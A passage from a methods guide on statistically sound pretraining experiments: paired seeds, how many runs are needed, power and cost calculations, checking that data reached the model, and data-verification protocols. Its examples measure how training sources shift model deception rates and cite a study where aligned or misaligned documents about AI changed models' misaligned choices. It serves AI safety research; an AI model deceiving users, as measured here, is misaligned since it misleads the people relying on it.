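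Random placement spreads a source with millions of documents almost evenly through the run. With a single document and eight seeds, there is a 29% chance that at least six of the eight exposures fall in the same half of the run. The experimenter can avoid this by dividing the run into eight parts and randomly assigning each seed a different part in which to place the document. This also allows a crude comparison of early and late exposure, though with only one seed for each part.

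The replacement material in a control run has to occupy the same positions as the source does in the paired treated run. An experiment that compares two sources needs the same placement for both. If stories appear throughout training and essays appear only in the last tenth, a difference between their effects could come from the timing.

When a source first appears late in training, both runs can branch from one checkpoint saved just before it, which saves compute. If that happens after 90% of training, a pair takes the compute of 1.1 full runs instead of 2. But pairs that branch from the same checkpoint share most of their history, so their results will probably vary less than those of complete runs. They also estimate the average effect for that checkpoint only. Branching from checkpoints of several independent runs makes the result more general, if such checkpoints exist.

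### When independent seeds are better

If the experimenter has to train every run anyway, pairing requires almost nothing extra once the data order is fixed. Its one statistical drawback is that a paired analysis has fewer independent observations for estimating the noise. With eight runs per arm, a paired difference has to exceed 2.36 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 2.14 for independent runs. A modest positive correlation between paired runs makes up for this.

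Independent seeds are the better choice when suitable control runs already exist. A developer who has already trained the control recipe with five seeds can spend the whole budget on treated runs, even if the original data order is no longer available. The Allen Institute for AI released three runs of the OLMo 2 midtraining stage with different seeds. Banaei and colleagues found that a control run with a different seed worked almost as well as the one with the matching seed for measuring the average effect of the documents they inserted. Old controls save money only if the hardware, software and all other settings are close enough to those of the new runs.

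Independent seeds are also more flexible. The arms can have different numbers of runs, and a crash ruins one run instead of a pair. Sometimes the runs cannot stay paired anyway, for example when the control run is shorter than the treated run or when both models go on to reinforcement learning.

Pairing is also unnecessary for a question about the spread of outcomes, such as whether a source makes extreme results more common. For example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues' measure of distributional influence does not depend on which runs share a seed.

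To test whether a source changed one particular released model, the experimenter should use that model's seed and data order in the control run. Even random characters can change the result of a run, so the experimenter should also repeat the original run several times with small, irrelevant edits at the same positions as the source. If the deception rate varies by 4 points among these repeats, a 3-point difference after removing the source is no reason to attribute the change to the source's content.

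## How many training runs are needed?

An experiment that includes the source in one training run and leaves it out of another has two observations, however many questions the two models answer. The unit of replication is whatever the experimenter assigns to a condition, which here is the whole run. Thousands of test questions can show precisely how these two models behave, but not how a third model trained with another seed would behave. Adding prompt wordings, repeated answers or checkpoints has the same limit, because they all come from the same two runs.

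The number of observations depends on the claim being tested. Three assistants fine-tuned from one base model with different seeds provide three observations about fine-tuning, but only one about pretraining.

### Why more questions stop helping

Suppose an arm has *n* runs, and every run answers the same *m* questions. The variance of the arm's average score is roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{q}}^2}{m},$$

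where σ<sub>run</sub> is the standard deviation between runs and σ<sub>q</sub> the standard deviation between the scores on single questions. (With several runs the second term is slightly too large, because luck in individual answers also averages out over runs.)

In an invented example, models deceive their users in about 20% of test questions, and runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 20% has a standard deviation of 40 points per question, since √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4. The arm's average then has these standard errors, in points:

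| Questions | 1 run | 4 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.83 | 2.24 | 2.10 |
| 4,000 | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.89 |
| 40,000 | 2.01 | 1.02 | 0.66 |

With one run, increasing the test from 4,000 to 40,000 questions hardly reduces the standard error, which can't fall below 2. Adding three more runs nearly halves it. But more runs can't make up for a very short test. Ten runs with 400 questions give an estimate no more precise than one run with 4,000.

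An analysis that treats the questions as the sample ignores chance variation between training runs, so it will often find effects that do not exist. If two runs of the same recipe were each tested on their own set of questions, this analysis would show a significant difference at the 5% level in 17% of cases with 400 questions, 55% with 4,000 and 85% with 40,000. A longer test makes this error more likely because it measures the chance difference between the two runs more precisely.

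When both arms answer the same questions, some of the question variance cancels out of the comparison, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. The variance between runs then makes up an even larger share of the variance that remains.

### How much runs differ by chance

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public set of repeated runs. It combines 45 newly trained small models with five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. At each size, nearly all seeds had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The two exceptions were both 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training. Ten runs is a small sample, but it shows the risk of relying on a single comparison. Two of those ten runs picked at random would include one normal run and one outlier 36% of the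 time, and a researcher could easily blame the difference on the data.

The models agreed less on individual answers than on overall accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. Two runs can therefore score the same while getting different questions right, and many of the answers that change when a source is removed would have changed anyway.

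Other experiments found larger differences in overall scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results for 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with eight different seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the runs used the same data order and differed only in starting weights. Scores varied less on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, and on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

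Holding one source of randomness fixed seems to remove little of the variation between runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. If the two sources contributed independently, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Five runs per figure are too few to distinguish the three, but the results are consistent with the finding that a tiny early difference can be enough to make two runs diverge.

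The variation between runs also depends on which stage of training is repeated. *GSLM2* (2026) studied speech models trained in two stages, first an encoder that turns sound into a usable representation and then a language model on top of it. On every metric in the paper, the estimated variance from repeating the encoder's training was larger than that from repeating the language model's. Repeating only the second stage, which takes less compute, would have missed most of the variation.

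Fine-tuning results also vary by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between fine-tuning seeds was roughly twice as large as the sampling error usually reported with evaluation results. *PRISM* (2026), which compares methods for organising groups of AI agents, repeated its post-training with three seeds. The new method's lead of 0.34 points on one arithmetic test shrank to an average of 0.06, as it was ahead with one seed, level with another and behind with the third. Its larger leads on five other tests held with all three seeds.

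An experimenter can use the checkpoints of one existing training run to find out which tests are especially noisy. *Signal and Noise* (2025) evaluated 465 models on 30 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it compared how far scores separate models trained on different data with how much the score fluctuates within a single run. Benchmarks with a high ratio of separation to fluctuation were more likely to rank datasets the same way for small and large models. Checkpoints from one run share that run's history, so their fluctuation can help in choosing between tests but can't replace the standard deviation between runs.

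### One method, two replications

The effect of the same treatment can be consistent across runs with one training recipe but erratic with another. In pre-pretraining, a model trains briefly on artificial sequences, such as interleaved pairs of brackets, before it trains on ordinary text. The bracket text is the source, and it is said to help the model learn language. A much-cited result held that it reduces the number of training tokens needed by 33%. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) point out that this figure came from one run.

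They tested the method on six European languages with three seeds per setup. Their smallest models covered 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens). The brackets helped in all three seeds in 20 combinations and hurt in all three in 6. In the other 22, the result depended on the seed. If the brackets made no difference and each seed were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, about 6 combinations would show a gain in all three seeds and about 6 would show a loss in all three. The 20 consistent gains therefore suggest a real benefit on average, though the combinations share baseline runs and so are not 48 independent tests. Seven of the 20 were in English, the only language in which the original claim had been tested.

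In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with three seeds, using models with 3 billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens of ordinary text. The intervals in this table are calculated from their rounded results, using the *t* distribution for three pairs.

| Outcome | Without brackets, by seed | Change with brackets, by seed | 95% interval for the average change |
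|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 54.3, 54.0, 54.5 | +1.9, +1.9, +1.7 | 1.5 to 2.1 |
| BLiMP, a grammar test | 79.7, 80.2, 81.3 | −0.3, +0.1, +0.9 | −1.3 to 1.8 |

Three seeds are plenty to show that the brackets raise the benchmark average, but too few to show whether they help or harm grammar. Someone with only the first seed could have reported that the brackets slightly harm grammar, and someone with only the third that they help. The interval for the effect on grammar includes both zero and a gain almost as large as the one on the benchmarks. To claim that the brackets have no effect on grammar, the researchers would need an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than any that would matter.

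BLiMP scores also varied considerably within runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared 12 combinations of model size and training mixture, mostly with single runs. In six of them, the grammar effect at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign from its average over the second half of training. This never happened with the effect on the benchmark average.

Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the gain to the brackets teaching the model to retrieve information from far back in a text. This explanation has weaker support than the gain itself. On a test of such retrieval, the 3-billion-parameter models improved in two seeds and got slightly worse in the third. The researchers acknowledge this and base their argument on the other combinations, where the improvement was more consistent.

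Several differences could explain why their main result varied so much less between runs than the one in the multilingual study. They used about 32 times as much ordinary text and batches of 512 sequences instead of 32, and they suggest that large batches reduce the noise in training. They also averaged their outcome over ten tests and six checkpoints, whereas Riazhskykh and colleagues measured how many fewer tokens a model needed to reach the baseline's loss. The standard deviation for one training recipe or outcome is therefore a poor guide to the standard deviation for another.

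### What 36 runs say about the noise

In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran every arm of a larger experiment with three seeds. From each of two web collections, they selected the 20% of documents whose word frequencies best matched those of seven tests, and compared this selection with a random sample. They trained models of two sizes on 70 billion tokens. A third selection method brought the total to 36 runs. The table gives average accuracy on the seven tests, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

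| Collection and model size | Random documents | Selected documents | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, 1.34 billion | 58.85% (0.56) | 62.49% (0.26) | 3.6 |
| DCLM, 3.33 billion | 62.95% (0.03) | 66.26% (0.20) | 3.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 1.34 billion | 59.12% (0.41) | 61.85% (0.15) | 2.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu, 3.33 billion | 62.80% (0.09) | 64.64% (0.21) | 1.8 |

All four gains are several times the variation between seeds. On four tests that the selection did not target, the changes ranged from −0.4 to +0.8 points, with standard deviations of up to 1.06, so none of those changes is convincing on its own. Kim and colleagues call their results descriptive because each arm has only three seeds, though they also report that a *t*-test gives *p* < 0.005 for the targeted gain in every row.

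The standard deviations are very uncertain. With three runs, a 95% interval for the true value extends from about half the measured value to six times it, so the 0.03 in the second row is too uncertain to plan an experiment around. If the true standard deviation is about the same in all 12 arms, pooling them gives an estimate of 0.30 points with a much narrower interval, from 0.24 to 0.42. An experimenter with several arms can do the same, even with only two or three runs per arm.

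Kim and colleagues also kept the training seed fixed and drew new random samples of documents. The resulting standard deviations, at most 0.56 points, were of the same order as those between training seeds. So if all the control runs use the same random sample of replacement material, part of the estimated effect may be peculiar to that sample. Drawing a new sample for each run avoids this and takes almost no extra work.

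### Repeating the wrong stage

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether language models' cognitive biases come from pretraining or from the instruction data used in fine-tuning. One example is the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. To measure how much the biases vary by chance, they first fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its usual instruction data three times, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases.

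The bias scores varied somewhat more across seeds than MMLU scores did. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and strong with another, so researchers using a single run could have reported a bias that the next run would not show. The average over seeds still correlated with the scores of the original released models, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

The researchers then trained each base model on the other's instruction data, again with three seeds. The resulting models resembled others with the same base model more than others with the same instruction data. Grouping by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data. The score is higher when models are more similar to their own group than to the other.

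This is good evidence that swapping these two instruction datasets changes the pattern of biases less than swapping these two base models. It is weaker evidence about pretraining in general. Itzhak and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning with different seeds, so the comparison between base models has one pretraining run on each side, and OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size. In the significance test, they shuffled the labels of individual models as if the models were independent, although half of them shared a base model. They found the same pattern in public models built on two more base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and they acknowledge that pretraining from scratch would have made the case stronger. Without it, they cannot show that the pretraining *data* caused the biases.

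### Calculating the number of runs

The number of pairs follows from the smallest effect worth detecting, δ, and the noise in a pair's difference. With σ for the standard deviation of measured scores across runs and ρ for the correlation within pairs, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. Power is the probability of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

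This formula treats σ as known, but in practice the experimenter estimates it from the same few runs. The *t* distribution allows for the extra uncertainty. In an invented example, σ is 2 points and the target effect is 3 points. Each run takes 20,000 GPU-hours and costs $35,000, the figures Tice and colleagues reported for their experiment on documents about AI.

| Correlation ρ | Pairs by the formula | Pairs by the *t* distribution | GPU-hours | Cost |
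|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 | 400,000 | $700,000 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 240,000 | $420,000 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 160,000 | $280,000 |

The correction matters most when there are few pairs. At zero correlation, the seven pairs given by the formula would provide only about 65% power, and nine pairs would provide just under 80%.

Smaller effects quickly become too expensive to detect. Detecting an effect of 1.5 points instead of 3, at zero correlation, takes 30 pairs and costs $2.1 million. Underestimating the noise is also expensive, because if σ is 3 points rather than 2, the experimenter needs 18 pairs instead of the original 10. It is therefore safer to plan with a σ near the upper end of its plausible range, and to assume a low correlation unless earlier pairs of the same kind show a higher one.

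If the budget fixes the number of runs, the same calculation gives the minimum detectable effect instead. With three pairs, a standard deviation of 2 points and no correlation, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 9 points. If the experimenter cares about an effect of 3 points, this experiment will probably find nothing, whether or not the source has one.

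When several treated arms share one control arm and the runs are not paired, the control arm should get more runs than each treated arm, because its error affects every comparison. The most efficient ratio of control runs to runs per treated arm is the square root of the number of treated arms. With four sources to test, the control arm should have twice as many runs as each treated arm.

### What one run per arm can support

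One run per arm gives no estimate of how much runs vary. But if the experimenter knows the standard deviation between runs, σ, from other runs of a very similar recipe, even a single difference can be informative. Two unpaired runs of the same recipe differ by more than 2.77σ only 5% of the time (1.96 × √2 = 2.77). If σ is 2 points, a difference of more than 5.5 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

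If σ is unknown, the same rule shows how large σ would have to be for chance to explain a result. The table applies the rule to three differences that Tice and colleagues found in their base models' rates of misaligned choices on the article questions.

| Change to the training data | Difference (points) | Standard deviation between runs that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned documents throughout | −35.5 | 12.8 points or more |
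| AI text filtered out | −13.8 | 5.0 points or more |
| Misaligned documents throughout | +6.1 | 2.2 points or more |

The true standard deviation for this test can't be estimated because no runs were repeated. A value of 13 points would be extraordinarily large compared with those in the replicated studies, which are mostly below 1 point for averages over several benchmarks. But 2.2 points would not be surprising for a measure of behaviour, given how much some of the bias scores varied. This check only addresses chance variation and would not reveal a flaw in the control run.

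Single runs can also provide strong evidence together if they cover many recipes. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested 12 combinations, and pre-pretraining raised the benchmark average in 11 of them. If each result were an independent coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur only 0.6% of the time. The grammar score rose in 9 of the 12, and a split at least that uneven would occur 15% of the time. Twelve single pairs of runs can support the claim that the brackets usually help, which for many purposes is more useful than 12 repetitions of one recipe. They can't show whether an odd result, such as the slight loss with one mixture at 1 billion parameters, was due to the combination or to chance variation in that run.

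When the expected effect is many times larger than the known variation between runs, two or three runs per arm are enough. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, an effect of 3 points is about seven times the noise in a single unpaired difference, and more runs would mainly make the estimate more precise. Running more than one per arm is still useful because an individual run can go wrong, as two of the *PolyPythias* runs did. With two runs in an arm, the experimenter can see whether they disagree, and a third usually shows which one is the exception. With so few runs, the analysis should use the standard deviation from earlier or pooled runs, because two pairs alone estimate the noise so poorly that their average difference would have to exceed 12.7 standard errors to be significant.

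## How can one check that each model was trained on the intended data?

Repeating a comparison does not help if every treated run misses part of the source, or if copies of the source enter every control run. Training programs often show no sign of such faults, because the loss falls as long as the model fits whatever text it receives. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training. The system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five newly released models, and 32 of them did not stop training. The problems concerned every part of training, not just the data.

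### How the data go wrong

Text passes through many programs before it reaches the model, and any of them can drop some of it by mistake. *No Second Run* (2026), an account of training a 30-billion-parameter model, counts more than 30 processing stages in six data pipelines. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a bug in the script that removes benchmark questions from the training data. The script dropped an entire dataset because of one flagged sample, though the team noticed before training began.

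Other text passes every filter but never reaches the model. TinyLlama's developers announced that a shuffling bug had kept about 35% of the small open model's data from loading correctly, and that the model might have trained on some data several times in one pass. Even a correct loader leaves some text unread if training stops before the end of the data. The OLMo 2 midtraining stage reads 97.1% of its chunks, so a one-chunk document has a 2.9% chance of being left out. Truncation can also remove part of a document. If a program keeps only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, a 10,000-token story loses more than half of its text, including the ending.

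When a long run stops and restarts, the model may also skip or repeat some batches if the loader does not resume at exactly the right place, as Cerebras' *Deterministically restart dataloader after pausing training* describes. The order can also go wrong between passes through the data. According to the documentation of OLMo-core's *data.data_loader*, a programmer who uses the loader outside the standard trainer has to call one function before each pass and another after it, or the data will be in the wrong order.

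The control run faces the opposite risk, that unwanted text gets into its data. The developers of Marin, an open 32-billion-parameter model, found that their mathematical text included test questions from GSM8K. They changed the preparation program to remove them, but the model still trained on an old copy cached on their cluster. The leak was easy to miss because it didn't raise the model's GSM8K score. With the standard prompt, the model scored about 22 points below the weakest model they compared it with. They attribute this to the leaked questions' format, which differed from the standard one.

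Marin's data order caused trouble too. To save memory, the loader calculated which block of data to read at position *x* as

$$p(x) = (ax + b) \bmod N,$$

where *N* is the number of blocks, and *a* and *b* are fixed numbers. Every block comes up exactly once, but if *a* is small, neighbouring blocks come up together. With *a* = 3, a batch of 8,192 blocks comes from a stretch of about 24,600, however large the dataset is. Late in training, the training loss shifted abruptly while the loss on held-out text stayed the same, which suggested that the batches had changed in character. After a restart with a better shuffle and different mathematical text, the problem disappeared. In a test of a source stored in one file, a shuffle like this could turn exposure throughout training into a few short bursts.

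A model can also receive a document without learning from it. The OLMo 2 trainer ignores the loss on any chunk in which a sequence of up to 13 tokens repeats at least 32 times in a row. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, this rule applied to 43 of the 24,081 inserted chunks, so two documents had no effect on the weights. Marin's trainer skipped any update whose size exceeded the recent average by more than two standard deviations. A rule like this may discard updates from a source of unusual text more often than updates from other sources.

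### Keeping records and testing them

The experimenter starts with a manifest that lists every document in the source and in the replacement material, with an identifier, the planned number of exposures and a hash of the tokens for each. The experimenter should compute the hashes from the files that the loader will open, after all filtering, truncation and tokenisation, and recompute them just before each launch. Matching hashes prove that the right text is on disk, but not that the loader reads it. In Marin's case, hashes of the corrected source files would have matched while the model trained on the old cache. Only an overlap search can find copies that the manifest does not list.

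During training, the program should log the identifiers of the documents in each batch at the point where it passes the batch to the model. At eight bytes per chunk, a log of the 12.2 million chunks in the OLMo 2 experiment would take up about 98 megabytes. Together with the manifest, the log shows which text the model received and when. A configuration file is much weaker evidence, because programs do not always follow it. In the same experiment, the file set one coefficient of the loss to 0.00001, but the trainer used 0.0001 instead.

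The experimenter uses the log to count each document's exposures and compares the counts with the plan. If a run crashes at step 10,400 and resumes from the checkpoint at step 10,000, the log lists 400 steps twice, but only the second pass shaped the final weights, so the count should exclude the first. It should also exclude masked tokens, skipped updates and updates with a learning rate of zero. Correct counts confirm how often each document was used, but not in what order, so Marin's shuffle would have passed this check.

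To check the order of the training data, the experimenter can calculate from the seed and the files which chunks each batch should contain, then compare the result with the log. The calculation should share no code with the loader, since a bug in shared code could cause the same error in both the calculation and the log. Wen and colleagues apply this principle to all their checks. Where a check's tolerance might hide a fault, they also put that fault into a copy of the input, and the check passes only if it detects the fault.

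*Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) compares the output of a newly written text-preparation program with that of the original program on the same documents. The first 100 million tokens were identical byte for byte. This agreement shows that the program carried out the recipe, but not that the recipe is right. For example, the inclusion rule could still cover the wrong documents.

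If training is bit-identical, the experimenter can also compare hashes of the two models' weights up to the first planned difference, as Speck and Shepard did at step 199. Matching hashes are strong evidence that the runs started from the same weights and used the same data and settings until then. Both runs may still contain the same fault, and the comparison doesn't cover later steps.

The training loss can also show whether paired runs received different data. The program computes each batch's loss before updating the weights, so the runs should have identical losses until the source first appears and different losses at that step. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, the losses of the models given the two prose passages differed by an average of 0.000175 nats at step 200, in the same direction for all eight seeds. The passages supplied only 194 of the batch's 261,888 predicted tokens. The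 difference confirms that the batches contained different text, but not that the models learned from it.

### Looking for a trace in the model

A manipulation check measures whether the planned difference in training data reached the model. The most direct one uses the probabilities that the models give to the source's text. For each document, the experimenter calculates the gain, which is the average log-probability per token in the treated run minus that in the control run. The check is then

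$$\text{average gain of source documents} - \text{average gain of matched unseen documents}.$$

The unseen documents are necessary because training on some documents changes the model's predictions on related ones, an effect called spillover. In the OLMo 2 experiment, predictions improved by 0.042 nats per token on scientific papers that neither run had trained on. Inserting a paper into the training data once added only a further 0.023. Matching by subject is also necessary. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 unseen papers with unseen forum posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

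The check works much better for collections than for single documents. An 80% chance of detecting the training took 13 matched pairs of documents when the control run shared the treated run's seed, 14 when it had a different seed, and 87 when the only comparison was the checkpoint from before midtraining. When documents were tested one at a time, even with the best control run, the standard score identified only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen ones.

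An experimenter can also plant a marker, such as a random string of letters, in the source's documents. Suppose they generate 100 strings by the same procedure, plant one and keep the other 99 out of the data. If the model never trained on the planted string, there is only a 1% chance that it would give that string a higher probability than all the others. Planting a different string in the control run's replacement material allows the same check on the control model, and ensures that the runs don't differ in whether their data contains such a string.

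A marker can prove only that the documents containing it were used in training, and an odd string may cause a filter to remove a document it would otherwise have kept. Scores for such text can also be erratic. In the OLMo 2 experiment, scores for random tokens varied so much between independent runs that the researchers excluded these texts from their pooled results.

Some comparisons should show no difference, so finding one reveals a fault in the test. Before the source appears in training, both runs should predict it equally well. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average gap at the last checkpoint before insertion was never more than 0.0011 nats. The control run should also predict the source's documents about as well as matched unseen ones. One part of the experiment failed this check because the inserted papers came from LaTeX typesetting code and the matched unseen papers came from PDFs.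 The control model had trained on neither group, yet it ranked a random inserted paper above a random unseen one 84% of the time. When the researchers scored both groups in the same format, this fell to 47 or 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A failed check can mean that the source never reached the model, or that the model learned from it and then forgot. In the OLMo 2 experiment, documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates gained 0.084 nats at their peak but kept 21% of this by the end. Those inserted after update 20,000 gained 0.022 nats and kept 82%. The experimenter should therefore save a checkpoint soon after the source appears, and run the check both there and at the end of training. If the source is spread throughout the run, each checkpoint can be used to test the documents added since the previous one.

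| Soon after exposure | At the end | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | Difference | The model learned from the source and retained some of it |
| Difference | No difference | The source arrived, but its trace faded or became too small to detect |
| No difference | No difference | The source did not arrive, the program masked it, or the check is too weak |
| No difference | Difference | The source arrived later or by another route |

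Evaluation documents can also reach a model through its post-training data. Banaei and colleagues found 16 of their evaluation documents in the official OLMo 2 post-training data and excluded them from the analysis.

### What an outsider can verify

An outsider who can only query the finished model has little evidence of what it was trained on, so better verification requires the developer's cooperation. Banaei and colleagues tested scores for detecting training documents. Without another model for comparison, these scores ranked a random document inserted into the training data above a random unseen one only 52 to 57% of the time, where chance is 50%.

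*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a way for developers to prove that they did the work of training a model. The developer gives a verifier the data order and intermediate checkpoints, and the verifier repeats selected stretches of training to check that each leads to the next checkpoint. The scheme aims to stop cheats who use less computing power than honest training, but it is vulnerable to false proofs. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examines false proofs that pass even though they contain updates no honest training could produce. An attacker can also choose starting weights close to the final ones, or alter and reorder the batches so that the updates lead to the desired model.

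*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the harder problem of verifying which data produced a model even if the developer spends a great deal of computing power on deception. The developer provides a transcript containing the data, code and checkpoints. The verifier can rerun any training segment between two checkpoints and measure how far the resulting weights are from the reported ones. The test must tolerate small rounding differences.

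A cheaper test relies on the fact that models briefly overfit to text they have just trained on. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define memorisation as

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out documents} - \text{loss on } d.$$

If the transcript is accurate, *M* should on average be highest at the checkpoint just after the segment that contained the document. This was the case for GPT-2 and for Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. In one experiment, the researchers faked checkpoints by mixing the weights of two real ones. Testing 1% of the training data was enough to show that the fakes lacked this pattern.

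The same measure gives an upper bound on how much of the claimed data the developer left out. If the model had trained on none of the claimed documents, about 10% of them should show rises in *M* as small as those in the lowest tenth of held-out documents during a segment. If only 2% do, at most about a fifth of the claimed documents are missing. An experimenter can use this to estimate how much of the source the model trained on, but the held-out documents should match the source. Otherwise spillover from the documents the model did train on could make missing documents look as if it had trained on them too.

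The protocol calculates the seed from hashes of all the training documents, to stop the developer from choosing a convenient data order or starting weights. Changing a single character changes the entire order. Paired runs need the same seed, but the treated and control runs have different data and would get different seeds. An experimenter could instead calculate one seed from the manifests of both runs and use it for both.

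Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests take about 1.3% of the computing power of the original training. Retraining one of the 18 segments in their GPT-2 run would add another 5.6%.

The protocol is much better at confirming that a source was present than that it was absent. A memorisation test needs the text, which the verifier won't have if the developer has concealed it. Retraining can expose hidden text, but only in the segments that the verifier repeats. If a developer hides the source in one of 18 segments and the verifier repeats three at random, the chance of discovery is one in six. An unusually large change in the weights can help the verifier choose the right segment. In the GPT-2 experiments, this worked when the researchers added 5% computer code to a segment. But they acknowledge that a modest amount of text in a few segments would escape detection, and that the method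 cannot yet detect copyright violations. This is a serious weakness when checking a control run that is supposed to lack a small source.

If training were reproducible bit for bit, a verifier with the same hardware could repeat a segment of it and require an exact match. Even one extra document in that segment would then normally cause a mismatch. But this protocol also requires access to confidential data and weights, and it does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data do not exist in advance.

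### When only part of the source arrives

Suppose the checks show that a filter removed 2,000 of the source's 10,000 documents from every treated run, leaving the replacement material in their place. The control runs contain none of the source. The treated models deceive their users in 30% of test conversations and the control models in 22%.

Analysis by *assigned* data compares the arms as planned and gives an effect of 8 points. This is the effect of adding the source to this particular pipeline, including its filter. A developer who will use the same filter for the next model needs this figure. Analysis by *consumed* data takes account of what the models actually trained on. To estimate the effect of the full source, the experimenter divides by the difference between the shares that reached the two arms:

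$$\frac{30 - 22}{0.8 - 0} = 10 \text{ points}.$$

If the control runs had also contained 10% of the source through stray copies, the divisor would be 0.7 and the estimate 11.4 points. Rescaling increases the standard error by the same factor as the estimate, so it does not make weak evidence stronger. For example, if the standard error is 2 for the original 8 points, it is 2.5 for the rescaled 10 points.

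The rescaled figure is correct only if the effect grows in proportion to the amount of the source, the missing documents are as influential as the others, and the delivered share is accurate. The first two assumptions can easily fail.

| If the measured effect is 8 points and ... | Effect of the full source |
|---|---|
| the effect is proportional and the missing documents are typical | 10 points |
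| the effect had already levelled off with 8,000 documents | 8 points |
| the missing fifth would have supplied half of the total effect | 16 points |

In the OLMo 2 experiment, memorisation grew in proportion to exposure, but a behaviour such as deception may not. The documents a filter removes are also rarely typical, because filters select by content. For example, a filter against harmful text could remove the stories that would have changed the model most.

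Rescaling requires weaker assumptions when the fault affects whole runs. Suppose two of ten treated runs loaded the control data by mistake, and the other eight received the full source. Dividing the assigned effect by 0.8 then estimates the average effect in those eight runs, even if the effect is not proportional to the dose. This assumes only that the two faulty runs behaved as control runs would have.

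Leaving out the two faulty runs can be riskier. It does little harm if someone mistyped a file name, because that error is unrelated to how the runs would turn out. But if unstable runs had to restart and the restart skipped the source, the eight remaining runs are the stable ones, while the control arm still includes unstable runs. Dropping the two control runs with the same seeds may not solve this, because a run can be unstable in one arm when the run with the same seed in the other arm is stable.

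The experimenter should report the assigned comparison first, because it needs none of these assumptions, and then the rescaled comparison with its assumptions stated. Banaei and colleagues likewise analysed all 7,814 inserted documents, including two that had no effect on the weights. Including those two dilutes the average effect by less than 0.03%.

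## When can random assignment stand in for separate training runs?

The experiments so far assign the source to whole runs, so each extra observation requires another run. But some outcomes can be measured separately for each document, such as the probability that the model gives to its text. For these outcomes, an experimenter can train one model on a random selection of documents and compare the outcome for those documents with the outcome for the documents left out. The documents are then the units of replication, and a single run can include thousands of them.

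### A coin flip for each document

Privacy researchers use a simple version of this design. They plant marker documents, called canaries, to find out how much a model memorises. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) flip a fair coin for each canary to decide whether it enters the training data. They train one model, score every canary (usually by how well the model predicts it), and guess that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not.

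The coin flips provide the comparison that would otherwise require a control run. If training on a canary doesn't affect its score, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and 60 or more correct guesses out of 100 would occur 2.8% of the time. Earlier audits trained many models on datasets that differed by one example. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) notes that the one-run method saves much computing power but can give a less precise bound on how much private information leaks.

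*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant in which the auditor groups the canaries into sets and trains on one random member of each. With sets of two, this is a matched-pair design. If the two members of a pair are about equally easy to predict, a difference between their scores is easier to attribute to training.

### Matched pairs of real documents

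Banaei and colleagues used matched pairs of documents to measure how one exposure to a real document affects a language model. They started with OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. They repeated its official midtraining stage, which covers another 50 billion tokens in 23,852 steps, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 pairs.

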